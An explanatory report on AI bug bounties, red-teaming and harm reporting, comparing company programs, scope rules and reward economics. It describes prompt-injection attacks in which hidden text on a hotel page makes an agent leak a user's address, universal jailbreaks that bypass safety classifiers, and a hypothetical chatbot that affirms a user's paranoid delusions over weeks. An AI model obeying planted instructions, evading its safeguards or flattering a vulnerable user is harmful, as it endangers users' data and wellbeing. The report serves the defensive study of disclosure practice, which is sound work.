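# Bug bounties, red-teaming and public harm reporting for AI systems

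## What are bug bounties, red-teaming and harm reports?

Bug bounties, red-teaming and harm reports are three ways for people outside an AI company to expose failures in its systems. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports of flaws, under rules the company publishes. In red-teaming, testers the company has chosen or invited try to make a system fail. A harm report is a person's account of a bad experience with a particular system, which they usually weren't testing. Bounties and red-teaming came from computer security, along with vocabulary that only partly fits AI.

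### Flaws, incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities

The broadest term is "flaw." *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a shared form for reporting AI failures, defines flaws as conditions or behaviors that allow a breach of some policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. The policy can be written or implied, and a flaw can exist before anyone is harmed. For example, a translation app has a flaw if it refers to every doctor as a man even though its maker promises gender-neutral results.

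An incident is an event that has already led to harm, loss or a policy violation. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of incidents. In both, lawyers filed court briefs that cited case law a language model had made up. This harmed the lawyers, their clients and the court, and no attacker was involved.

A hazard is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. For example, a chatbot that produces convincing citations to nonexistent cases is a hazard if people are using it for legal research, even before any lawyer relies on it.

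Longpre and colleagues define "vulnerability" in the same words as "hazard", adding only that safety engineers say "hazard" and security professionals say "vulnerability". Their reporting form separates the two better than their definitions do. On the form, the reporter states whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it. If such a person could use it, the flaw is a vulnerability. For example, an email assistant has a vulnerability if it obeys instructions that a stranger has hidden in an incoming message (security researchers call this prompt injection). The invented case law was damaging too, but an attacker could not have exploited it.

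### The life of a report

Suppose a researcher notices that an online shop is showing her other customers' orders. The shop runs a bug bounty, so she reads its scope, the published rules on which systems and kinds of flaw the program accepts. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a joint guide by American, British, Dutch and Japanese security agencies, advises companies to let researchers exploit a flaw only as far as needed to confirm it exists. She stops once she has confirmed the flaw, then submits a report describing what she saw, how to repeat it and how bad it could be. The guide suggests that the shop reply within two or three business days.

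Staff then triage incoming reports, sorting them by validity, severity and who should handle them. Many reports go no further than this stage. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, a coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University, warns that some reports have too little detail for anyone to reproduce the problem, and that others describe problems the company already knows about.

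If the report passes screening, someone has to reproduce the flaw. Aaron Portnoy began doing this work in 2006 at the Zero Day Initiative, a program that buys software flaws from researchers and reports them to the software's makers. In Duo's *Lawyers, Bugs, and Money*, an oral history of bounties, Portnoy recalls that one submission could involve installing the software, debugging it, tracing the root cause, checking that an attacker could exploit it, and suggesting a price.

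Developers then write a fix. The CISA guide recommends letting the researcher check it and looking for the same kind of mistake elsewhere in the product. The shop pays her, then publishes a notice that describes the flaw and the fix and, if she agrees, credits her. Some companies publish on a fixed schedule. Google automatically makes reports about its Chrome browser public 14 weeks after it marks the bug as fixed.

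Only the payment makes this a bounty, and the CISA guide treats payment as optional. The rest is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately and gives it time to fix the flaw before anyone publishes. If the researcher posts the flaw at once, thieves learn of it while customers can't protect themselves. If she never publishes, customers don't find out they were exposed, and the shop has little reason to hurry.

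Keeping a bug secret isn't safe either, because other people are looking. Pedram Amini, who helped found two bug-buying programs, told Duo that three researchers in different parts of the world once sent in the same bug at about the same time. Charlie Miller, a four-time winner of the Pwn2Own hacking contest, prepared two attacks on Apple's Safari browser one year, but a week before the contest the organizers announced that each entrant could win only once. Miller kept the spare and won with it the next year. In the meantime, anyone else who found the same bug could have exploited it. The waiting period therefore has to end at some point. CISA cautions that long embargoes do not necessarily reduce risk and that each additional party involved makes a leak more likely.

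### How bounties grew up in software

In 1983 the software firm Hunter & Ready offered a Volkswagen Beetle to anyone who found a bug in its new operating system. Few companies copied the idea. Netscape offered cash and merchandise in 1995 for security bugs in a test version of its browser, and in 2004 Mozilla began to pay $500 for critical ones. Lucas Adamski, who directed security engineering at Mozilla, explained to Duo that a system is as strong as the number of smart, motivated people who have tried to break it, and that no company can hire them all. Buyers on an underground market were also paying for the same discoveries, and bounties gave researchers a legal way to sell them.

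Many companies still expected researchers to report flaws for free. Miller and two fellow researchers responded with a campaign called "No More Free Bugs", but by Miller's account it backfired. People stopped reporting flaws, so companies released fewer patches. Outsiders can't measure a product's security directly but can see its patches, so the software looked safer to them, and the companies were delighted. Similarly, when an AI company points to a short list of reported flaws, outsiders can't tell whether the system has few flaws or few people are reporting them.

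Bug bounties became common anyway. Google has run a bounty program for its web services continuously since November 2010, and SecurityWeek reports that the company paid out a record $17.1 million in 2025. Most bounty hunters and most companies now deal with each other through specialist platforms. In *Bounty Everything*, Ellis and Stevens interview hackers who use these platforms and describe them as gig workers, with the insecurity that entails.

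Bug bounties now struggle with the volume of reports, because AI tools have made plausible ones easy to produce while engineers still have to check each one. On October 1, 2026, Google stopped taking reports of product vulnerabilities through the bounty for its open-source software. The company blamed a rise in automated submissions, most of them invalid (Markovic, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, 2026). Google's other bounties stayed open, and it promised an update on this one in early 2027.

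### What changes with AI models

A report about an AI model is seldom as clear-cut as a report that the shop shows other people's orders. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, argue that the software process needs substantial changes before it can handle reports about AI models, largely because everybody expects these models to make mistakes.

Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so one prompt can get many different answers. If a question draws a dangerous answer 1% of the time, a reviewer who asks it ten times has about a 90% chance of never seeing the problem (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90), and would need about 300 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. But if people ask that question a million times a day, about 10,000 of them get the dangerous answer. This is why Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*,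 want each report about a model's outputs to state how often the bad output appears.

It also means that one bad output may prove very little. Cattell and colleagues use the example of a spam filter. A report that it missed one email is of little use, because its maker and users already know it misses some, but a report of an easy way around it is valuable. Some outputs are unacceptable even once, and the paper offers no formula for telling which failures these are, so someone has to judge case by case.

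McGregor and colleagues encountered this problem at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024. Over two days, 495 people wrote 200 flaw reports about OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and the organizers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool. Reviewers sent most submissions back at the first stage, most often because the hacker had shown one instance of a kind of failure the reviewers already knew about, without evidence of a systematic problem. One working attack is enough proof in ordinary security work, but these reviewers wanted something closer to a small scientific study.

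Flaws in AI models are also harder to fix. A programmer can correct the line of code that exposed the orders, but a model's behavior comes from its training, so there may be no such line. Cattell and colleagues list the remedies as retraining the model, changing its architecture or redefining what it is for. Companies also update the models they host without showing users a version number, so a reporter who can no longer reproduce a flaw may not know why.

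Sometimes the flaw is in how components are connected. While handling the DEF CON reports, the reviewers discovered that they had connected OLMo to its safety filter more permissively than they intended, which made the combined system easier to misuse. Testing the model alone would not have revealed this. Longpre and Appel point out that a flaw in one company's model often appears in similar models elsewhere, so the finder may need to warn several developers.

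People also disagree about what counts as a problem. Showing strangers each other's orders is clearly a problem, but the DEF CON reviewers also had to rule on outputs, such as certain depictions of religious figures, that are illegal or taboo in some cultures and celebrated in others. In other cases, the harm depended on why the user wanted the information, which the reviewers could not know.

Cattell and colleagues use Facebook's content moderation, in which software and human reviewers apply a complex rulebook to billions of people, to show how either side of such a dispute can be wrong. A critic can collect examples that look damning but reflect only the ordinary error rate, and the company can dismiss a real problem by citing statistics that no outsider can check to claim that the system is performing within its normal limits.

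How a flaw is defined favors some parties over others. Cattell and colleagues define a flaw as any unexpected behavior outside the model's defined intent and scope. This gives reviewers a document to judge against, but the model's maker usually writes it, so a maker who promises little will have few flaws by this definition. The definition in *FLARE-AI* also covers implicit policies, so more complaints qualify, but it doesn't settle whose expectations count. Longpre and colleagues concede that deciding what is reportable involves value judgments that others may dispute.

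### Three practices and one question

| Practice | Who takes part | What the organizer asks for | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty | Outside researchers, in open or invitation-only programs | Valid reports of flaws within a published scope | The company triages and reproduces the report, pays the finder and works on a fix |
| Red-teaming | Testers whom a company or event organizer has chosen or invited | Deliberate attempts to make the system fail, usually in areas fixed beforehand | The testers hand over their findings and the company decides what to change |
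| Open harm reporting | Anyone the system affects | An account of what went wrong, with no fixed list of flaws | Whoever runs the channel combines the reports and looks for patterns |

These categories overlap. The DEF CON event, for example, was billed as a red team but also paid bounties. In both bounties and red-teaming, somebody invites a search and decides in advance, more or less tightly, what the searchers should look for. Both can be called targeted flaw disclosure. Open harm reporting starts instead with whatever happened to people. One harm report may prove as little as one spam email that a filter missed, so the method depends on aggregation, which means combining many reports to learn how a system behaves overall.

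There is a decent case that inviting testers to look for specified flaws can stand in for hearing from the people affected. Skilled testers can find a flaw before it hurts anyone, and they can be taught to supply the evidence a developer needs. Google's experience with automated submissions also gives some idea of what might need sifting if anyone could submit a report.

A bounty that pays for ways to attack a system gives nobody a reason to look for a lawyer who trusts case law the system invented. A wider scope might help, but the DEF CON event gives some reason for doubt. The organizers gave little direction and invited reports of any gap between the model and its documentation, including harmless ones, yet most submissions still tried to get past the safeguards. McGregor and colleagues attribute this to the audience, who come to DEF CON to understand control systems deeply. If they are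 right, a program's findings depend on who is searching as well as on what it pays for.

The clients in those court cases were not searching for flaws. The obvious place for them to complain to the chatbot's maker would have been customer support, but CISA advises companies to keep vulnerability reports out of that channel because staff there may overlook or undervalue them.

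## What do AI companies' bounties cover and exclude?

The large AI companies pay the public for reports of security flaws in their products. Some also pay for reports of ways to hijack AI agents, systems that take actions such as browsing or sending email. They rarely pay the public for showing that a model said something it shouldn't. OpenAI and Anthropic pay testers they have accepted into private programs for certain jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model produce what its safeguards should block. Most other complaints about what a chatbot says go to unpaid feedback channels.

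### OpenAI's three programs

OpenAI opened its security bounty in April 2023, and Fortune (2023) reported that testers had found 14 vulnerabilities within about a day. The program covers ordinary software flaws, such as a way to read another customer's chats. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) lists the core products as ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex and the API Platform, which other companies use to build on OpenAI's models. In November 2026 OpenAI raised the rewards and announced short campaigns to test newly launched features.

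OpenAI's bug bounty rules, as they stood in July 2024, excluded issues with the content of prompts and responses unless they also had a security impact that reviewers could verify directly. The listed exclusions included getting the model to say bad things or write malicious code. Finders had to keep a vulnerability confidential until OpenAI authorized its release, which the company aimed to do within 90 days.

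On March 25, OpenAI (2026) added a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that could cause harm without meeting the criteria for a security vulnerability. Much of its scope concerns agents. It accepts reports that planted text can hijack someone's agent, or that an OpenAI agent performs forbidden actions on OpenAI's own website at scale. It also accepts reports of other agent actions if the reporter can point to plausible and material harm. Outside the agent categories, it covers leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways to evade account bans or controls against automated use.

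OpenAI staff can move a report between the safety and security bounties. For example, a flaw that lets users reach data they have no permission to see belongs in the security bounty. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the safety bounty follows the security bounty's rules, with several additions, and covers the connectors that link ChatGPT to outside services.

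OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty excludes jailbreaks, but the company pays for a few of them privately. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) opened for applications in April. Its single challenge was to find one prompt that would get the model to answer five biosafety questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. Only GPT-5.5 in the Codex desktop app was in scope.

On July 9, OpenAI (2026) turned that contest into a permanent private program called the Bio Bounty, which covers its frontier models from GPT-5.6 onward. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts must sign a nondisclosure agreement.

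### Anthropic's program on universal jailbreaks

Anthropic also pays for universal jailbreaks, which its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* defines as general techniques that reliably get a model to break policy whatever the user asks. A narrow jailbreak works only for a particular question or context.

Anthropic's bounty targets its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that screen conversations for dangerous content. To judge whether a technique for bypassing them is universal, Anthropic gives accepted testers a set of harmful biological questions and grades how detailed and accurate the model's answers are. Testers can apply at any time through the bounty platform HackerOne, and those accepted get free access to a copy of the latest model with its filters in place. Ordinary security flaws, such as a badly configured server, fall under a separate disclosure policy.

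Everyone who joins Anthropic's program signs a nondisclosure agreement. Members may say that the program exists and that they belong to it, but they need Anthropic's permission to reveal the test questions, details of the classifiers, or any jailbreak, including one that Anthropic has already fixed.

The case for secrecy is stronger here than for the leaky online shop. Once the shop has fixed its website, describing the old flaw puts few customers at risk, but a published biological jailbreak might still work on another company's model. The drawback of secrecy is that outsiders can't tell how many universal jailbreaks testers have found, or how long each one worked, unless Anthropic publishes the numbers.

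### Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Google set up a dedicated AI bounty in October 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the bounty's scope includes attacks that change a victim's account or data, leak sensitive information without the user's approval, or extract a model's parameters, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. The bounty excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues.

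That looks contradictory, because planting instructions in a web page or email is an obvious way to change a victim's data. Google's older rules accepted a prompt injection if the victim couldn't see it and it changed the victim's account (Google, 2023). This suggests that Google pays for damage to someone's account, but not for the technique alone.

Google wants users to send complaints about content through the feedback buttons in its products. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) explains that the buttons capture the model version and the user's context, which safety staff need to diagnose the model's behavior.

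Google also runs invitation-only hacking events. Its first event devoted to AI, held in Tokyo in April 2025, produced more than 70 reports, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. By comparison, Google received just over 140 reports about its generative AI products in the first year it offered rewards for them.

Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* covers the consumer versions of Copilot, including those on Windows, phones and WhatsApp. It excludes attempts to leak the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its model. It also excludes content-related issues, though researchers can submit these through the same portal under the label "AI derived harm". Researchers should report flaws in an underlying OpenAI model to OpenAI. These could include bad Copilot answers, which OpenAI's public bounties don't pay for either.

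The scope of Microsoft's Copilot bounty barely changed in 2026. The only recorded revision that year updated the instructions for getting started. Microsoft also ran a bounty on the workplace version, Microsoft 365 Copilot, from February 17 to March 18, but only for participants in a live hacking event.

Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines*, last updated on November 20, 2026, set common terms for its bounties. Anyone aged 14 or over may take part, except for certain groups such as recent employees and residents of countries under US sanctions. Finders must keep a flaw confidential until Microsoft fixes it, and for another 30 days they must withhold details that would help attackers. A finder who sets Microsoft a deadline for the fix forfeits the bounty, so the confidentiality period has no fixed end. Microsoft may suspend people who send large numbers of reports that no human has checked.

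The evidence on Meta is older and comes from a July 2025 comparison of seven AI companies' practices by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology. The institute reported that Meta limited its bounties to privacy and security issues, such as extracting a model's training data.

xAI's reporting instructions from February 2026 direct security flaws to a public bounty on HackerOne, and prompt injection and jailbreaks to a safety email address. The instructions offer no reward for reports to that address. A hijacked agent could thus earn its finder money at OpenAI and nothing at xAI.

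| Program | Accepts | Excludes | Who may join | Nondisclosure agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty | Security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT, Codex, the API Platform and other products | Model content without a security impact (July 2024 rules) | Public | No separate agreement, but details stay confidential until OpenAI authorizes release (July 2024 rules) |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Agent hijacking, harmful agent actions, leaks of proprietary information, evasion of account controls | Jailbreaks and general content-policy bypasses | Public, by application through Bugcrowd | Same basic rules as the security bounty |
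| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biological questions | Everything else | Applicants OpenAI accepts | Yes |
| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty | Universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed biological information | Technical security flaws, which have their own channel | Applicants Anthropic accepts | Yes |
| Google AI bounty | Attacks that alter a victim's data, leak sensitive information or extract a model | Jailbreaks, alignment issues and prompt injection as such | Public | No, but finders must give Google time to fix the flaw |
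| Microsoft Copilot bounty | Security vulnerabilities in consumer Copilot | Content issues, leaks of the system prompt, prompt injection that affects only the attacker | Public, from age 14 | No separate agreement, but the terms require silence until the fix and limit details for 30 days after |
| xAI bounty | Security vulnerabilities with a demonstrated impact | Flaws that don't affect xAI's users or employees | Public | None in its reporting instructions |

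### How jailbreaks stayed out of public bounties

OpenAI's first bounty paid more for flaws with greater severity and impact, but it excluded model behavior. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quoted the company's explanation that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". OpenAI asked people to report such issues through a separate form.

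Google made a similar choice that October. It excluded jailbreaks and hallucinations (false statements that models make up), noting that its products already had a channel for reporting them. Brown and Jaycox (2024) later defended the exclusion of jailbreaks more fully in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. A jailbreak usually affects only the session of the person who typed it, so its effect on other users is hard to assess. Google pays whoever reports a bug first, but it can be unclear whether two differently worded jailbreaks are the same bug. There may also be infinitely many jailbreaks for any one model, so Google might never finish fixing them.

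These are good reasons not to pay for each jailbreak separately. But Brown and Jaycox also write that jailbreaks have real negative effects and that researchers kept asking Google to include them. They planned grants for selected researchers to study jailbreaks, partly to find ways of sorting duplicates and measuring impact.

Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* announced an invitation-only round in August 2024 in which testers attacked a safety system the company had not yet released. A jailbreak counted as universal if it got the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions. This gave reviewers a fixed threshold for success and tied each success to a harm Anthropic had named beforehand. The round covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers as well as cybersecurity. The current program concentrates on biological threats.

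The Future of Life Institute compared Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI, and found that only Anthropic had a bounty for universal jailbreaks. For OpenAI, the institute listed only a one-off scheme that gave safety researchers early access to new models, with no announced payments. That entry is now out of date, as OpenAI had run private campaigns on biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 by March 2026 and has since made its Bio Bounty permanent.

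Public programs have meanwhile expanded mainly toward agents, which fits Google's complaint about victims. When chatbots could only produce text, the person who manipulated one was usually the only person to see the result. An agent with access to someone's email can be manipulated into leaking it to a stranger, which harms an identifiable victim. OpenAI's 2026 safety program therefore covers some of the model behavior that its 2023 bounty excluded, but it still pays nothing for a jailbreak that only produces forbidden text.

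A bounty can cover ordinary jailbreaks. 0DIN's *Program Scope*, which sets the rules for a bounty on many companies' models, lists bypassing a model's guardrails as a paid category, but values it far below stealing a model's weights.

### Why companies want these rules

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty accepts a hijacked agent only if the attack works at least 50% of the time. This rule saves reviewers work. Without such a rule, according to Brown and Jaycox, Google staff who can't reproduce a report don't know whether they have made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the behavior appears about once in a hundred attempts. If an attack works half the time, a reviewer has a 97% chance of seeing it at least once in five attempts, whereas a flaw that appears 1% of the time can take hundreds.

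Seeing an attack succeed once isn't enough to confirm that it meets the threshold. If a reviewer makes ten attempts and accepts any attack that succeeds at least five times, an attack with a true success rate of 40% would pass about 37% of the time, and one with a true rate of 60% would fail about 17% of the time. OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify how many attempts reviewers or testers should make.

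OpenAI's threshold also excludes attacks that often fail but are easy to repeat. A planted instruction that hijacks 10% of the agents that read it doesn't meet the threshold, but it would hijack about 100 agents if 1,000 visited the page.

OpenAI excludes general content-policy bypasses, such as getting a chatbot to use rude language or give information that anyone could easily find with a search engine. This limits the number of reports, since people can make chatbots swear in endless ways and OpenAI would learn little from reviewing each one. Google's 2023 rules likewise excluded harmful uses of AI that were already possible with other tools. These exclusions also rule out harms that depend on how a chatbot presents information. For example, a search engine may list a dangerous diet, but a chatbot can recommend it to a particular teenager every evening.

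Companies also decline to pay for problems they already know about. Microsoft excludes whole categories of vulnerability for which it is still investigating broad fixes. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, excludes prompt injection from its coding agent's bounty because it already knows of the technique. It wants reports that show the agent reaching outside its assigned project or getting changes into the project without the required review. Excluding known problems makes sense if the aim is to buy new information, but it means a widespread problem can stop earning rewards before anyone has solved it.

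Several programs require a victim other than the tester. Microsoft doesn't normally pay for prompt injection that affects only the attacker, and xAI excludes what it calls self-exploitation. This makes sense in computer security, where someone who breaks into their own account harms nobody else. But a chatbot user can come to harm in a private conversation without any attack, and a rule meant to exclude harmless tricks can exclude that case too.

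OpenAI will consider flaws outside its listed categories case by case if they have a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The first condition excludes speculative reports, and the second makes it likely that engineers can act on the reports OpenAI pays for. The second also follows OpenAI's reasoning from 2023, when it said that model safety issues were not discrete bugs. It excludes flaws that can be fixed only by retraining the model or rethinking the product, even if they cause serious harm.

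### Three reports under OpenAI's rules

Suppose OpenAI receives three reports. In the first, a researcher asks a ChatGPT agent to compare hotel prices. One hotel's page contains hidden instructions to send the user's home address to a stranger, and the agent follows them. The researcher repeats the test 20 times with her own account and a page she controls, and the attack works 13 times.

Her report belongs in the Safety Bug Bounty because it involves a third party's text, a leak of sensitive information and a success rate of 65%. If staff find that the agent's behavior exposes an ordinary security hole, they may move the report to the security bounty, where it could still earn a reward. If the attack had worked in only six of 20 tests, she would have missed the threshold, even though it would still have stolen an address through the hotel page nearly a third of the time.

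The second report comes from a student who spent an afternoon getting ChatGPT to insult him. His screenshots are genuine and the prompt works every time, but that doesn't make his report eligible for a bounty. The Safety Bug Bounty specifically excludes jailbreaks that produce rude language, the security bounty's 2024 rules excluded getting the model to say bad things, and the Bio Bounty covers only biological questions. His report belongs in the form for feedback on model behavior, which pays nothing.

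The third report comes from a woman whose brother has talked to ChatGPT every night for six weeks. At first he wondered whether his neighbors were watching him. The chatbot responded with sympathy, then helped him interpret their movements, and eventually agreed that the flashing light on their router was a signal. He has stopped going to work. He believes the chatbot is right and sees nothing to report, so his sister sends in the conversations with his permission.

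None of the listed categories fits. No attacker planted any text, and the chatbot took no action beyond talking. It leaked no company secrets, and the brother didn't evade any account controls. Unlike the student, he wasn't trying to get around a content policy, but that doesn't put the report in scope.

The sister's report could then qualify only under the case-by-case clause. She can make a serious argument for a direct path to harm, although a reviewer might reply that her brother was already becoming ill. The requirement for discrete remediation steps is harder to meet, because no single reply caused the problem and many of them would look kind or harmless on their own. Making the model less agreeable over weeks of conversation probably means changing how OpenAI trains it, and she can't know what change would work.

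A specialist might do better with the same evidence by simulating many long conversations, measuring how often the chatbot endorses a delusion, and proposing a specific change, such as a check that runs when a conversation keeps returning to the same fear. OpenAI might accept that report, since the clause leaves the decision to its staff. SecurityWeek reports that the program's highest rewards go to severe, consistently reproducible issues that come with clear recommendations.

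The sister's evidence is a chat history and the fact that her brother is unwell. The security bounty's 2024 rules also told testers to interact only with their own accounts unless OpenAI authorized otherwise, which suits a researcher better than a worried relative. She would most likely have to use the same feedback form as the student who complained about the insult. In 2024 OpenAI promised a prompt initial response to people who submitted vulnerabilities through the bounty, but it said only that its researchers could use reports from the form to improve the model.

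## How are rewards set, and what do they buy?

Companies set the reward for an accepted report mainly by how much damage the flaw could do and which product it affects. OpenAI pays up to $7,500 in its Safety Bug Bounty and up to $172,000 in its security bounty. When Google raised its software bounties, it received reports of many more of the most serious flaws, but the total number of flaws reported rose much less. Most bounty hunters earn little. Very little is public about what AI companies have paid for safety reports.

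### How a company prices a flaw

A typical bounty publishes a table of maximum rewards. In Google's main bounty, the maximum depends on the kind of vulnerability and the tier of the affected site, with Tier 0 covering sites where a break-in would have global impact. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), who studied the program in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, explain that reviewers then choose the actual sum based on how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw and how good the report is. Hunters therefore know only the maximum reward when they start work.

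OpenAI's security bounty opened in 2023 with rewards from $200 for minor flaws to $20,000 for exceptional ones, according to ITPro's *OpenAI to pay up to $20k in rewards*. The company raised the maximum to $100,000 in March 2025, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*.

OpenAI raised its rewards again in November 2026, keeping that maximum but changing the rest of the table. Pogorelec reports that the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000. These increases probably matter more to most hunters than a higher maximum would, since few will ever find an exceptional flaw.

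Bonuses can raise the total to $172,000. OpenAI multiplies the base reward for high-quality reports and pays more to hunters in the higher tiers of a five-tier loyalty program. Its short campaigns on new features have separate bonus pools.

The quality multiplier rewards researchers for work that OpenAI's engineers would otherwise have to do. A reliable proof of concept, meaning a working demonstration of the attack, isolates the bug and shows when an attacker could exploit it. OpenAI's engineers already use the company's own models to find and reproduce vulnerabilities, so a vague suspicion from outside is probably worth little to them. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that as AI tools make suspected bugs easy to find, other programs should also come to place more value on reports with reliable reproduction, a list of affected versions and guidance for a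 patch.

OpenAI also applied the new ranges to reports it hadn't yet paid for, and topped up bounties it had awarded in the previous 30 days. This was fair to hunters who had just reported flaws. Back pay also gives hunters who expect rewards to rise less reason to delay a report.

Universal jailbreaks don't fit a severity table, so OpenAI's Bio Bounty offers a single set reward for finding one. In July 2026 OpenAI raised it from $25,000 to $50,000 and said it might grant smaller awards for partial successes at its discretion. Anthropic has also raised its reward for universal jailbreaks, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

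The reward for finding a way to hijack someone's agent is much lower. Tom Quinn of the news site DIGIT reported that the Safety Bug Bounty pays at most $7,500. The researcher who used a hotel page to steal a home address could therefore earn less than a tenth of the base reward for an exceptional security flaw.

| Program | Top reward | Earlier top rewards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | $20,000 in 2023 |
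| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | $7,500 at launch in 2026 | None |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | $50,000 | $25,000 until July 2026 |
| Anthropic universal jailbreak bounty | $35,000 | $15,000 in August 2024, $25,000 in May 2025 |
| Google AI bounty | $20,000 | None |
| Google main bounty, Tier 0 | $101,010 from July 2024 | $31,337 |

These prices don't measure how much harm a flaw could do. Wang and colleagues note that exploit brokers, who buy ways to attack software, tend to offer orders of magnitude more than bounty programs do, though only for a narrow range of bugs.

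### Is the search worth a hunter's time?

A hunter who cares only about money can estimate the hourly return on a search by multiplying the reward by the chance of filing the first valid report, then dividing by the hours the search will take. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Search | Chance of payment | Reward | Expected pay | Hours | Expected pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreak at the old price | 2% | $25,000 | $500 | 40 | $12.50 |
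| Universal jailbreak at the new price | 2% | $50,000 | $1,000 | 40 | $25 |
| Routine website flaw | 40% | $1,500 | $600 | 10 | $60 |
| The same flaw with more rivals | 20% | $1,500 | $300 | 10 | $30 |

A bug hunter with a 2% chance of winning $50,000 has expected pay of $1,000 per attempt before costs, but a 98% chance of earning nothing. After 20 such attempts at 40 hours each, or 800 hours of work, the hunter still has about a 67% chance of having earned nothing (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). Doubling the prize doubles the expected pay but doesn't change that risk. A prize like this suits people who have a salary from another job or would enjoy working on the problem anyway.

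The Bio Bounty's test adds to the risk, because one prompt must get answers to all five questions. If a prompt has an 80% chance on each question, and the chances are independent, it succeeds on all five only 33% of the time. A further 10% chance of a $5,000 partial award would add $500 to the expected pay and cut the chance of earning nothing from 98% to 88%. But partial awards are discretionary, so a hunter can't count on them.

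When a company pays only the first finder, hunters also risk earning nothing for a correct report. If three hunters each spend 20 hours finding the same $3,000 bug, the company pays $3,000 for 60 hours of work, and two of them get nothing. The rule makes sense for the company, which learns nothing new from the second report, and it stops friends from sharing a bug so that each can claim the reward. But it also weakens the incentive created by the quality bonus, because while one hunter improves a report, another can submit a rougher one first.

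More hunters can mean more duplicate reports. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) cites a study by Zrahia and colleagues, which found that valid duplicate reports rose disproportionately when the COVID-19 pandemic brought more people into bounty work. The increase in duplicates reduced what a hunter could expect to earn from valid work.

### What Google got for tripling its top reward

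In July 2024 Google roughly tripled the maximum reward for Tier 0 bugs in its main bounty and left Tier 3 rewards unchanged. Wang and colleagues, most of them at Google, compared the 18 months before the change with the six months from July onward. They counted 957 distinct vulnerabilities from 487 researchers. Their comparison group was two other Google bounties that hadn't changed their rewards.

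The average payment per bug rose by 177%, from $1,507 to $4,175, while the number of bugs rose by 37%, from about 35 a month to 48. The ratio of these two percentages, which economists call the elasticity of supply, is about 0.2, meaning that doubling the average payment went with about 20% more bugs.

These averages imply that Google's monthly spending rose from about $53,000 to about $202,000, or roughly $11,500 for each additional bug. The bugs also became more serious, which makes the extra spending easier to justify. Reports that reviewers marked as exceptionally good rose from 1.5 a month to 4.7. Tier 0 bugs, which the study's percentages imply had come in about once every three months, rose by three a month.

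The evidence is stronger for high-value bugs than for the total. When Wang and colleagues excluded bugs in Google's cloud products, which got their own bounty in October 2024, the rise in the total disappeared but the rise in high-value bugs remained. The two comparison programs had no significant increase in either, which makes a general surge in bug hunting a less likely explanation. However, the Tier 0 result is based on only about six bugs before the change and 20 after it. The estimated elasticity for those bugs is 7.2, with a confidence interval from 2.2 to 32.4, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

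The number of newcomers per month barely changed. Hunters who already knew the program shifted toward high-value bugs, and a small group of unusually productive newcomers arrived. Wang and colleagues suggest that hunters are either professionals, who seek the highest rewards, or incidental hunters, who come across a flaw while using a product. Once the payment is enough to make a report worth writing, a larger one makes little difference to incidental hunters.

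This may explain an apparent conflict with earlier work. Sridhar and Ng, whose study Oyama and colleagues summarize, examined more than 3,800 program-months of HackerOne data. They found that higher bounties typically did little to increase the number of reports, and concluded that money wasn't most hunters' main motive. That can be true of most hunters even if the few who find the worst flaws respond strongly to higher bounties.

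If AI testers respond to rewards as the professionals in Google's study did, the doubled Bio Bounty should attract some skilled people who would otherwise have worked on something else. But the study covers ordinary software flaws found before AI bug-hunting tools became widespread. Anyone could enter Google's bounty, while OpenAI has to accept biology testers before they can take part, so a larger reward can only add testers whom OpenAI accepts.

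### What hunters earn and what they complain about

In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) asked 56 bug hunters to list what affected their choices, then asked 159 to rate the resulting 54 factors, and interviewed 24.

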